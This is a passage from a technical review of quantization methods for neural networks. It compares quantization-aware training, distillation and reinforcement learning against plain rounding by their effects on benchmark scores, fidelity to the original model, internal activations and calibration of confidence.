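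The label "QAT" does not always make this difference clear. Almeida Felicio found that Google's QAT versions of Gemma 3 stayed closer to the original models than versions that were simply rounded, but Google had trained the QAT versions to match the originals' probabilities.

### Equal loss, different model

Xin and colleagues compared the two losses on Llama Nemotron Super V1, an NVIDIA reasoning model with 49 billion weights. They trained NVFP4 versions on about 0.3 billion tokens from the model's own fine-tuning data and tested them on 5,000 held-out samples (about 8 million tokens).

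| | Cross-entropy on the text | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.408 | 0 |
| QAT | 0.408 | 0.311 |
| QAD | 0.416 | 0.004 |

Quantization-aware training (QAT) brought the model's loss on the text back to the original's, while quantization-aware distillation (QAD) left its perplexity about 0.8% higher than the original's. However, the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the original's was close to zero after QAD and much larger after QAT.

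The two measures can disagree because cross-entropy has the same blind spot as perplexity: opposite changes in log-probability cancel out.

Xin and colleagues conclude that QAT changes the output distribution so much that it is "effectively acting as an additional post-training stage". Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, chiefly through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. QAT with the task loss repeats the fine-tuning step. It uses the same loss and the same kind of data, and updates the same weights. It only adds rounding in the forward pass, so the model trains further on the dataset while learning to cope with rounding. NVIDIA's *Enable NVFP4 Inference for Nemotron with Quantization-Aware Distillation* calls this "re-learning" with the task loss.

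Two missing comparisons weaken the result a little. Xin and colleagues give no KL divergence for PTQ, so their figures don't show whether QAT moved the model further than plain rounding would have. It probably did, since *QATFactory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports average divergences between 0.03 and 0.16 for five other models rounded to NVFP4 without training, although KL figures from different models and texts are only roughly comparable. Xin and colleagues also didn't train the 16-bit original for another 0.3 billion tokens on the same data, which would have separated the effect of the extra training from the effect of the rounding.

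### What the extra stage does to abilities

The effect on benchmarks varied greatly between models. These are the scores on AIME25, a set of 30 hard competition problems in mathematics, averaged over 48 attempts at each problem:

| Model | Main kind of post-training | Original | PTQ | QAT | QAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 | fine-tuning | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2 | fine-tuning | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
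| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 7B | reinforcement learning | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

QAT did the most damage to AceReason, a small model for mathematics and code. Plain rounding lowered its score by 4.8 points, and QAT lowered it by 17.4. Xin and colleagues trained it on "cold-start" data, the worked solutions its developers had used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had since changed how the model solved problems, and QAT taught it the older solutions again. QAD used the same texts safely because its target at every token came from the original model rather than the solutions.

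Nemotron 3 Nano, which was also trained heavily with reinforcement learning, shows the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, it scored 73.0 originally, 71.6 after PTQ, 66.0 after QAT and 72.7 after QAD. The QAT version scored lowest even though part of its training data consisted of answers from the reinforcement-learned model.

QAT still beat PTQ on all four benchmarks for Llama Nemotron Super. On AIME25, it recovered 9.2 of the 13.7 points lost to rounding. In Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL, a vision-language model with a single fine-tuning stage, QAT matched QAD. On chart reading, for instance, QAT scored 89.8 and QAD 89.4. Xin and colleagues attribute this result to the model's simple training history and the small loss from PTQ. That small loss also makes the test uninformative, because PTQ had lowered scores by at most about one point on any of the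 six benchmarks, leaving little for either method to recover.

One way to read these results is that QAT helps a model adapt to rounding but also moves it towards the dataset. The adaptation helps more when rounding does heavy damage, but when the damage is small, the harm from moving towards the dataset can outweigh the benefit, as it did for Nemotron Nano 9B V2. Results at 3 bits fit this account. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rounded two reasoning models so coarsely that plain rounding nearly destroyed one. They then trained each model both ways on a set of mathematics solutions. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

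| Model | Original | Plain 3-bit rounding | Trained on labels | Distilled from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 10.4 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.9 | 0.8 | 61.5 | 73.6 |

Both models recovered when trained on labels, but distillation beat label training by 2.5 points on the 1.5-billion-weight model and by 12 on Qwen3-4B. Lv and colleagues suggest that distillation gives smoother targets, which preserve the model's uncertainty. The choice of training data could also explain the gaps. DeepSeek R1, a larger model, wrote the solutions used as labels, and the 1.5-billion-weight model had learned to reason from R1's output. The labels therefore resembled what it would have written itself, so the two losses had similar targets. Qwen3-4B had learned to reason in a different way, so the labels pulled it towards R1's style.

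Sometimes the developer wants a new model. In *QUASAR*, Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no post-training and so no finished behaviour to preserve, to solve mathematics problems. Fine-tuning at 16 bits raised its average on five benchmarks from 24.2 to 46.1. Rounding the fine-tuned model to 4 bits with GPTQ reduced the average to 44.1, while using QAT during fine-tuning gave 45.1, one point more.

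### Recovering mathematics from code

QAD compares the original and quantized models on a set of texts, but those texts don't have to cover everything the model can do. When Xin and colleagues trained AceReason on code alone, it scored 62.0 on the mathematics benchmark AIME25, the same as after training on both code and mathematics. After training on mathematics alone, it scored 53.1 on a coding benchmark, compared with 53.3 after training on both. The original model's probabilities carry information about how it reasons in general, and they also help the quantized model correct rounding errors that affect every kind of text.

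Even very poor data did limited harm. When trained on random tokens, QAD scored 60.0 on AIME25, slightly above PTQ's 58.7, and just below PTQ on the two other benchmarks. The team also had the original model answer its reinforcement-learning prompts and kept the wrong answers. They report that this beat training only on correct answers, but it scored only 1.4 points higher on AIME24 and 0.3 higher on coding, and slightly lower on AIME25.

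Xu and colleagues found similar transfer in Qwen3.5-9B. In three of four matched comparisons, a version distilled on code did at least as well on AIME25 as one distilled on mathematics. However, both studies tested transfer between two closely related subjects that reward long, careful reasoning. Lv and colleagues used less closely related data and found that a 3-bit model distilled on Wikipedia text was much worse at mathematics than one distilled on mathematics solutions. In one run, they first chose the rounding using mathematics problems as calibration data. Accuracy dropped sharply once training on Wikipedia began and never returned to its starting level.

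QAD can also fail when its settings are poorly chosen. For Nemotron Nano 9B V2, raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) from one millionth to one ten-thousandth cut the AIME25 score from 71.5 to 65.2. The same model also scored lower with a larger, 12-billion-weight teacher (69.8) than with its own original as the teacher. On Nemotron 3 Nano, distillation using only answers to reinforcement-learning prompts scored 82.7 on AIME25, below PTQ's 85.0, but it beat PTQ on the other four benchmarks.

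Rounding errors in the loss calculation can also make a student drift away from its teacher. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) started a student as an exact copy of its teacher and trained it only to match that teacher. The correct gradient is zero, so the student should not have changed. But tiny rounding errors in PyTorch's standard code produced a nonzero gradient, and the student's top choice eventually differed from the teacher's in up to 97% of cases. The experiment's learning rate was at least a thousand times what Xin and colleagues recommend for QAD, so this doesn't cast doubt on the NVIDIA results. Still, it means developers should check a distilled model's answers as well as its loss.

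These results all concern ability. Xin and colleagues report no measure of safety or calibration, and they use the word "calibration" to mean choosing scales for PTQ. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, long documents, instruction-following and reading images. Instruction-following comes closest to general conduct. On that test, Nemotron Nano 9B V2 scored 90.3 originally, 89.8 after PTQ, 86.2 after QAT and 89.3 after QAD, so QAT lowered the score by about four points and QAD did slightly worse than PTQ, which involves no training. For each trained model, the team took the ten versions with the lowest validation loss and picked the one with the best average on the benchmarks they report. This favours trained models over PTQ when the gap is about a point, but it can't explain a gap of 16 points between QAT and QAD.

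### Quantization-aware reinforcement learning

If fine-tuning data undoes what the model learned through reinforcement learning, another remedy is to include the rounding in the reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes answers to a set of problems (the rollouts), a program checks them, and an update makes the successful answers more likely. NVIDIA's *Quantization-Aware RL (QARL)*, a guide to its training software, describes a version that uses rounded weights both to write the answers and in the forward pass of the update. The backward pass stays in high precision, with the straight-through estimator as in QAT. Because the model learns from its own answers, it isn't pulled back toward older solutions in a fine-tuning dataset.

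Many developers already quantize half of this loop to save time. Writing answers takes about 70% of the time in reinforcement learning, according to Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QaRL*, and a 4-bit model writes faster. But if the update still runs at 16 bits, one model writes the answers and a slightly different one learns from them. The usual correction weights each token by

w = (probability under the model being trained) / (probability under the model that wrote it)

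When both sides use the same precision, w stays near 1. When a quantized model generates the text, w can drift far from 1, especially in long answers, because each odd token becomes part of the text the model continues from. Gu and colleagues saw long answers decay into repetition and garbled text. Garbled tokens have very low probabilities, and small changes in low probabilities produce large ratios. A rise from 0.77 to 0.80 is a ratio of 1.04, while a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 is a ratio of 2.5. A few garbled tokens can therefore dominate an update.

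Their remedy runs the forward pass of the update in the same low-bit arithmetic used to generate answers, and discards whole answers whose ratios fall outside a set range. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the average mathematics score was 52.1 with 16-bit training, 45.7 when only answer generation was quantized, and 51.2 with the remedy, which trained 1.3 times as fast as the 16-bit run.

Xu and colleagues measured how this affects the finished 4-bit model by training Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 1,024 steps and averaging its scores on five mathematics benchmarks. The 16-bit run scored 52.1, which fell to 48.1 after plain rounding to NVFP4. The quantization-aware run scored 50.8, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The study compared quantization-aware training only with plain rounding, so it doesn't show whether ordinary reinforcement learning followed by QAD would work better.

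Reinforcement learning also can't repair a model that rounding has already broken. Lv and colleagues applied it directly to their 3-bit version of the 1.5-billion-weight model, and the average score rose only from 10.4 to 10.8, because a model earns almost no rewards if it can solve almost none of the problems. After distillation had brought the score to 55.5, reinforcement learning added 1.3 points. NVIDIA reports that its method converges with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations but has a known convergence problem when both are at 4 bits, a setting in which distillation does converge.

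Large developers have nonetheless built rounding into post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes MXFP4 training for the model's expert layers, with true 4-bit weights during rollouts so that the model generates text in training exactly as it will for users. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the expert layers of Kimi K2 Thinking with INT4 weights during post-training and reports every benchmark score at that precision. The documentation of verl, an open library for reinforcement learning, describes NVFP4 training as a way to keep the model that generates text and the model being trained from diverging. *TRACE* (2026) extends the approach to activations and the key-value cache, with experiments on models of up to 2.4 trillion weights.

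Quantization-aware reinforcement learning does not restore an original model, because the reward depends on whether answers pass a check. A 4-bit run and a 16-bit run can therefore reach similar scores while behaving differently. Xu and colleagues found similar rewards and answer lengths in their two runs but did not report the KL divergence between the finished models. Where no 16-bit original exists, as with Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small, users can only test the 4-bit model directly.

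### Changes beneath matching outputs

Even QAD, which does aim at a copy, constrains only the model's outputs. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Matching*, a team at PayPal, looked at what happens inside. They compared activations with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score of how similarly two models arrange the same tokens. Let X and Y hold the activations of the two models for the same tokens, with the average subtracted. Then

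CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations match up to a rotation and a change of scale. It falls when tokens that lay close together in one model lie apart in the other.

| Nemotron 3 Nano | AIME25 | Average CKA | CKA in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PTQ | 85.0 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
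| QAD | 87.9 | 0.958 | 0.740 |
| QAD with a CKA term in the loss | 88.3 | 0.994 | 0.985 |

Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) brought benchmark scores closer to the original model's than post-training quantization (PTQ) had, but moved the internal activations further away. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the last layer's similarity to the original fell from 0.99 after PTQ to 0.86 after QAD, while AIME25 accuracy rose from 62.9 to 68.5. This can happen because many different activations produce nearly the same output probabilities, and the KL loss depends only on those probabilities.

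Tu and colleagues interpret the drift as harmful shortcut learning. Their own figures don't support this very well, since PTQ preserved the activations best of the standard methods but had the lowest accuracy. Better evidence comes from adding a loss term that rewards high CKA, which raised AIME25 accuracy by a further 3.8 points in the Qwen model but only 0.4 in Nemotron. The Nemotron scores for the original, PTQ and QAD are identical to those Xin and colleagues published, so Tu's team may have reused them rather than measured them again, which would make a 0.4-point difference hard to interpret.

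Even if the drift does not reduce accuracy, it matters to developers who monitor models with small classifiers that read internal activations. A classifier fitted to the original model could fail on a QAD version whose answers look the same, so developers would need to retest it on the quantized model.

### How far closeness reaches

A low KL divergence at a given position limits how much any token's probability can have changed there. QAD reached a KL divergence of 0.004 on Llama Nemotron Super. At any single position with that value, no token's probability can have changed by more than about 4.5 percentage points, because Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to √(KL/2). But 0.004 is an average over positions in a particular body of text, and behaviour can still change in at least two ways despite this low average.

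A small KL divergence per token can add up to a large one over a long answer. For an answer that the original model writes, the KL divergence of the whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. At 0.004 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a total of 4, which is large enough to allow almost completely different answers. Developers also usually measure KL on finished texts, where a small error at one token can't affect what comes next, but a model generating its own text continues from its errors.

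Counathe and colleagues found a clear case in Qwen3.5-9B rounded to NVFP4. "Distilled" here means ordinary QAD. The last column averages ten hard benchmarks, many of which involve long answers or long documents.

| Version | KL divergence | Same top token as the original | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 100% | 60.9 |
| GPTQ | 0.029 | 94.5% | 39.4 |
| Distilled | 0.033 | 94.2% | 52.6 |

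GPTQ preserved the original model slightly better than distillation by both measures of closeness, but it scored 13 points lower, and the versions made by PTQ often failed to finish long answers. One remedy is on-policy distillation, which NVIDIA supports in the same software as its reinforcement learning. The quantized model writes the text and the original supplies target probabilities for it, so the quantized model learns to recover from its own errors.

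The effect on divergence also varied with the kind of text. Xu and colleagues distilled the same Qwen model with both weights and activations at 4 bits and measured its KL divergence on three collections. Compared with plain rounding, KL fell on Wikipedia text and on the Pile, a broad mixture of sources, but rose from 0.095 to 0.101 on UltraChat, a set of conversations. Average accuracy still improved from 65.4 to 68.9. On the same model in the same format, GPTQ had a lower divergence than plain rounding in the tests by Counathe and colleagues but a much higher one in those by Xu and colleagues. The test texts differ, and the GPTQ set-ups may too.

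Average KL divergence can hide even a large change in behaviour on rare prompts. Suppose one position in a thousand is the start of a reply to a harmful request, and the original model refuses there with a probability of 99%. If the quantized model refused with a probability below 2%, the KL divergence at those positions would be about 4. Averaged over all thousand positions, that adds only 0.004, so a model could match the original everywhere else, lose nearly all its refusals and still have the same average KL divergence that QAD achieved. If the test text contains no such requests, the change adds nothing to the average.

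This is a worst case, and these studies give no evidence that QAD damages refusals in particular. The transfer from code to mathematics gives some reason to expect that distillation helps beyond its training texts, but those skills are related, and the transfer weakened when Lv and colleagues used Wikipedia text to recover mathematics. These results don't establish how well a model's refusals survive distillation on mathematics and code. A developer can test this by measuring the divergence on harmful requests and reading the replies.

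## What happens to a model's confidence, and to decisions that rely on it?

Many systems use a model's confidence as well as its answer. An insurer, for example, might let a model settle a claim when it gives its top answer a probability of at least 80%, and send the rest to a person. Quantization can change that probability without changing the answer, so the model may start settling claims that a person used to check. In language models, post-training quantization (PTQ) usually changes calibration only a little on average, but the change is large for some models and tasks. For quantization-aware training (QAT), the direct evidence comes from image classifiers.

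### Measuring confidence

A model's confidence in an answer is usually the probability it gives to that answer. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten or fifteen, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where group b holds n_b of the n answers. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Adaptive calibration error is a variant in which every group holds the same number of answers.

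The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood both grade each answer separately, then average the results. In their simplest form, where c is the model's confidence in its answer, the Brier score uses (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. The negative log-likelihood uses −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A language model's ordinary task loss is the negative log-likelihood applied to the next token of a text.

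ECE can be misleading on its own. In the example, 70 of the 100 answers are right, so a model with 70% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0, even though its confidence wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence distinguishes them with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count as half). An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

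| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.609 | 0.62 |
| 80% and 60% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.62 |
| 70% and 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.50 |

The constant 70% has a better ECE than the first row but is worse on every other measure. For this reason, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, recommends AUROC over ECE when a model's confidence hardly varies.

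Some researchers use a measure from psychology called the M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ (which reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) by d′ (which reflects how well the model does the task). The ratio is risky for comparing a quantized model with its original because a drop in d′ alone raises it. If rounding lowers d′ from 1.0 to 0.8 and meta-d′ stays at 0.8, the ratio rises from 0.8 to 1, which looks like an improvement in confidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that recent research has also challenged the older view that the M-ratio is independent of task performance.

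### Calibration and fidelity

A quantized model can be better calibrated than the original and still be a poor copy of it. Suppose the first row of the table describes the original model and the second describes a quantized version that gives the same answers. The quantized version is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence in 50 answers has dropped from 90% to 80%. A system that acts only on answers with confidence above 85% would act on those 50 with the original model but on none of them with the quantized one. An exact copy would leave the system's behaviour unchanged, but it would also be as overconfident as the original.

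Fidelity therefore needs its own measures. Researchers compare the probabilities of the original and quantized models using KL divergence or the related, symmetric Jensen-Shannon divergence, or they track how far the margins have moved. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) aims for fidelity by training the quantized model to match the original's probabilities.

### Language models after rounding

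In an early study of this question, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used GPTQ to quantize models from four families (BLOOM, OPT, LLaMA and Mistral) to 4 bits and tested them on six commonsense benchmarks. Calibration error mostly rose, including from 37.8% to 41.9% for LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a text. But it sometimes fell, for example by 3.5 points for the smallest OPT model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

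On HellaSwag, the four models with about 7 billion weights assigned less probability to the correct answer after rounding, with drops ranging from 0.6 points for OPT to 3.1 for LLaMA. But their average confidence in the answers they chose changed by at most 0.3 points, and it was about 95% even when those answers were wrong.

Proskurina and colleagues also found that confidence moved most on questions where the original model had been unsure. This is partly because, with two options, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the top probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. That change is about five times as large when p is 50% (0.25δ) as when p is 95% (0.05δ).

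Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, reached a milder conclusion. They quantized five models to 4 and 8 bits and called the effect on calibration "generally minor". Llama 2 7B became better calibrated at 8 bits on every task, while at 4 bits its calibration improved on some tasks and worsened on others. Mistral-7B's calibration tended to improve, and that of two Qwen 2.5 models stayed the same or got worse. Confidence usually fell slightly at 4 bits, though some drops were larger. On a test of detecting toxic comments, Llama 2 7B's confidence fell by 13% and its accuracy by 14%. When confidence and accuracy fall by similar amounts, calibration can stay about the same even though the model has become much less accurate.

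The two studies share three benchmarks and one model, Mistral-7B, but they measured confidence differently. Proskurina's team multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in each possible answer, while Singh and Sajjad had the model answer with a single token. They also used different 4-bit methods, and either difference could change the result.

Later studies also found that the effect is small on average but large in some cases. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 8-bit and AWQ versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. ECE and AUROC typically got worse by less than 5%, with larger declines in small models. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a model with 0.6 billion weights. Its ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.182 at 16 bits to 0.332 at 4 bits, as its accuracy dropped but its confidence in the answers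 it chose did not.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*. They tested eight models, each with up to 8 billion weights, on nine benchmarks, for a total of 72 settings. For each of six methods of rounding to 4 bits, they counted in how many of these settings each measure was worse than in the original model. The table gives the range across the six methods.

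| Measure | Share of settings in which rounding made it worse |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76–85% |
| ECE | 58–67% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 64–85% |
| Brier score | 78–86% |

One further method in Yang and colleagues' fuller results worsened ECE in 74% of settings. These shares count every increase, however small, so chance alone would give about 50%. The lower figure for ECE, 42 settings out of 72, could be chance, but the higher one, 48 out of 72, probably isn't. The average change in ECE, reported for four of the methods on two sets of benchmarks, was small, ranging from an improvement of 0.009 to a worsening of 0.015. The Brier score got worse more often than ECE because it also depends on how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy had fallen in most settings.

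Whether quantization improves or worsens a model's calibration depends on whether the original model was overconfident or underconfident. Losing some confidence without losing accuracy, for example, improves an overconfident model's calibration but worsens an underconfident model's. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about 4-bit models that work with images. We therefore can't predict from one model's results which way quantization will move another's calibration.

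### QAT in image-text models

In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) compared QAT with PTQ on a large scale, using ten models of the type introduced by OpenAI's CLIP. These models match images with text but don't write text. Each has one encoder for images and another for text, and each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers. To classify a photograph, the software compares the photograph's numbers with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match.

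The team applied eight PTQ methods and eight variants of QAT, with 8, 6 or 4 bits for the weights and 8 for the activations. They sometimes rounded only the image encoder and sometimes the text encoder as well. With three training sets and three random seeds, this produced more than 8,000 quantized models and 700,000 test results. The QAT runs were very short, using 1,000 captioned images each. Some used only a contrastive loss, which pulls matching images and captions together, as in the original training. Others added a term that kept the model's internal features close to the original's, so they were partly distillation.

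At 8 bits for both weights and activations (W8A8), nearly 40% of about 20,000 test results had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the 32-bit original, and 8.5% had both a lower ECE and higher accuracy. Among versions that kept nearly all of their accuracy, post-training quantization of both encoders raised ECE by 98% on average compared with the original, while quantization-aware training lowered it by about 5%.

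Bouguerra and colleagues attribute the damage from PTQ to a single number called the logit scale, which turns similarities into probabilities:

p = softmax(scale × similarity)

Suppose the two best captions have similarities of 0.30 and 0.27, and the scale is 100. Their scores differ by 3, so if we ignore all other captions, the top one gets a probability of 95%. If rounding narrows the gap from 0.03 to 0.02, the scores differ by 2 and the probability falls to 88%. The model still picks the same caption, but the scale no longer suits its similarities. QAT can compensate for this.

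A developer can also retune the scale afterwards. Raising it to 150 in the example would restore the 95%. When Bouguerra and colleagues retuned the scale for models with both encoders rounded, the average ECE fell to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the 32-bit originals. Adjusting one number can therefore repair a quantized model's calibration. However, the team had not retuned the originals on the same data, so the result isn't evidence that quantized models are better calibrated than equally well-tuned originals. Accuracy fell by about 6.5% with each of the three collections of captioned images the team used, but calibration held up significantly better with a cleaned-up collection than with noisier ones.

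The paper's account of which models benefit is less convincing. Models first trained on carefully selected images often became better calibrated, and Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding noise dampens overconfidence. But in their own plots, models of this kind started out underconfident. The overconfident models had been trained on noisy web data, and the ECE of those models rose by 49%. In a poster for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they instead emphasise how well calibrated a model was to begin with, reporting that badly calibrated models tended to improve and well-calibrated ones to get worse. Almost any random disturbance would produce some of that pattern, because a model with an ECE near zero has little room to improve.

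Results also vary widely among PTQ methods and among QAT methods. Bouguerra and colleagues counted a quantized version as a failure when it lost more than 5% of its accuracy on a test set. Overall, 44% of PTQ results and 25% of QAT results failed. But a PTQ method that first rotates the activations, which spreads unusually large values over many dimensions, failed only 5.6% of the time, while a QAT method that trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) failed 42% of the time. Rotation combined with learned rounding steps had no failures.

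### Unfamiliar images and misleading backgrounds

A model should be less confident about images that belong to none of its classes. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing such images, and it is scored by how well confidence separates them from familiar ones. In tests by Bouguerra and colleagues, detection rose and fell almost exactly with accuracy (correlation 0.994), and QAT at W8A8 preserved it well. Among versions that kept their accuracy, detection improved by 2.5% to 18% for one model, ConvNeXt, depending on the method, and changed by a few percent at most for the other nine. When versions that lost accuracy were included, ConvNeXt's average change ranged from a loss of 2.6% to a gain of 0.1%. Much of its apparent improvement may therefore come from excluding those versions.

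Quantization also increased the models' reliance on misleading clues. The team tested this with photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. If a model recognizes 80% of animals in their usual surroundings and 60% in unusual ones, the relative gap is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%. The table shows how many percentage points quantization added to this gap.

| Method | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
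|---|---|---|---|
| Simple PTQ | +2.6 | +2.8 | +12.5 |
| QAT with the contrastive loss | +1.6 | +2.1 | +9.1 |
| Rotation with learned rounding steps | −0.1 | +0.2 | +4.0 |

QAT reduced the harm but did not remove it, and at 4 bits even the best method made the model rely more on backgrounds. A model could therefore become better calibrated on ordinary photographs while a larger share of its errors came from unusual ones.

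### Gains without fidelity

PTQ versions whose image features stayed closer to the original's tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.32), but QAT versions showed no such relationship (−0.03). Among the versions that beat the original's accuracy, those whose features had moved further from the original's tended to gain more (−0.32). These correlations are weak, but they fit language-model results in which QAT recovered performance while moving away from the original. A developer who chose among QAT versions by closeness to the original would not have found the most accurate ones.

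Bouguerra and colleagues explain many of their findings by treating quantization as a filter. They split the image features into independent components and ordered them by strength, meaning how much they vary between images. Rounding adds a similar amount of noise to every component. If the noise has a strength of 1, a component of strength 100 is almost unchanged, while one of strength 1 becomes half noise. The strongest components carry broad features such as overall shape, and the weak ones carry fine detail.

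In tests on one CLIP model, the quantized versions classified images better than the original when they could use only the eight strongest components, and worse when they could use only those beyond the first 64. A model that depends less on fine detail should cope better with blur and noise, and resistance to artificial corruption of the images did rise, by 8.9% on average. Performance on sketches and other unfamiliar styles fell slightly. The poster also reports a test with real 8-bit arithmetic instead of a simulation, in which severe blur lowered a CLIP model's accuracy by 30.7 points, compared with 35.6 points at 16 bits.

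The explanation is plausible for blur. It is weaker for backgrounds because it assumes the misleading clues are mainly in the strong components, and the paper doesn't test this by removing those components one at a time. For calibration, the mismatched scale is a simpler explanation, and retuning the scale repaired most of the damage.

These results may not hold for 4-bit language models. The largest calibration error arose when the team rounded two encoders separately and then compared their outputs, and an ordinary language model has no such step. The main results used 8-bit weights. A language model also builds each answer from many tokens, so an early change can affect everything after it, while a CLIP model makes one comparison per image. The training losses were also different, and the QAT runs used only 1,000 examples.

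### QAT in language models

No one seems to have published measurements of a language model's calibration before and after QAT. Proskurina and colleagues left the question to future work in 2024, and the later language-model studies described above also quantized models after training had finished.

Theory gives some reason for optimism. Suppose that in a certain context the next token is "the" 80% of the time. If the model gives it a probability of p, the expected loss is

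−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, where it equals 0.500. It rises to 0.545 at an overconfident 0.9 and 0.526 at an underconfident 0.7. This loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it is best on average when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. The Brier score is another. ECE is not, because a model that always states 70% confidence could achieve a perfect score.

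The ordinary task loss rewards a model for being calibrated on its training text. Because QAT applies this loss to the rounded weights, it should reduce any miscalibration that rounding causes, and it could correct some that the original model already had. QAD should instead reproduce the original's calibration, including any overconfidence.

In practice, training can make a model overconfident. Once a model gets nearly all of its training examples right, it can keep lowering the loss on them by becoming more confident, even if that confidence is unjustified on new examples. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) shows this in fine-tuning without quantization. Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4%, while its ECE more than doubled, from 2.8% to 6.3%. QAT on a small dataset could have the same effect.

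The guarantee also applies only to predicting the next token of similar text. It doesn't cover a model's confidence that a long answer is correct, or confidence that the model states in words. Reinforcement learning weakens the guarantee further, because a reward that depends only on whether an answer passes a check doesn't encourage calibrated probabilities.

In the NVIDIA comparison of QAT and QAD, QAT brought the cross-entropy on held-out text, which is the average negative log-likelihood, back to the original model's value. This is only an indirect hint about calibration, because models with very different calibration can have almost the same likelihood. In the table of worked examples above, the first and third rows differ by only 0.002 in negative log-likelihood, yet one has an ECE of 0.05 and the other an ECE of 0.

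### Thresholds and abstention

Changes in confidence especially affect systems that abstain when confidence is low. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 before quantization, and 0.95 and 0.05 afterwards. The answer stays the same, so the change doesn't affect accuracy or flips. But with a confidence threshold of 80%, the original model would abstain and the quantized one would answer.

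This example is made up, and the measured changes were much smaller. On average, the margin between the top two options moved by 0.14 to 0.19, depending on the method. A typical shift would turn 0.51 and 0.49 into about 0.59 and 0.41, still below the threshold. The danger is greatest for questions that were already close to the threshold.

Rounding also made confidence slightly less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the original models averaged 84.2% confidence when right and 70.7% when wrong, a difference of 13.5 points. After rounding with GPTQ, using random questions as calibration data, the averages were 80.6% and 68.2%, a difference of 12.5 points. If answers below a confidence threshold are withheld, keeping the original model's threshold after rounding would withhold more right answers. Lowering it would recover some of them but let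 through more wrong ones.

Developers sometimes correct for quantization with a fixed rule. *BitCal-TTS* (2026) proposes one for reasoning models, which can stop thinking once they are confident enough. It multiplies the confidence score by 0.85 for models with 4 bits or fewer. If the threshold for stopping is 0.8, this has the same effect as raising it to 0.94, so the model thinks for longer. The factor is a design choice, not a measured value. Lowering the score makes sense if quantized models are overconfident, but many of the 4-bit models that Singh and Sajjad tested were already slightly less confident than their originals. It would be safer to choose the threshold by running labelled examples through the quantized model itself.

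### Deciding whether a question has an answer

Some tasks include abstaining as an option. Yang and colleagues used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. The model chooses between "answerable" and "unanswerable", so a flip between them changes whether the system responds.

GPTQ's results depended heavily on the calibration data. The team's own method selects questions that the original model is unsure about. The model scores 1,024 candidates, half from a science exam and half from SQuAD's training set. The method then combines the lowest-margin questions with generic samples to form a calibration set of 128, and runs GPTQ as usual. The table gives averages over eight models.

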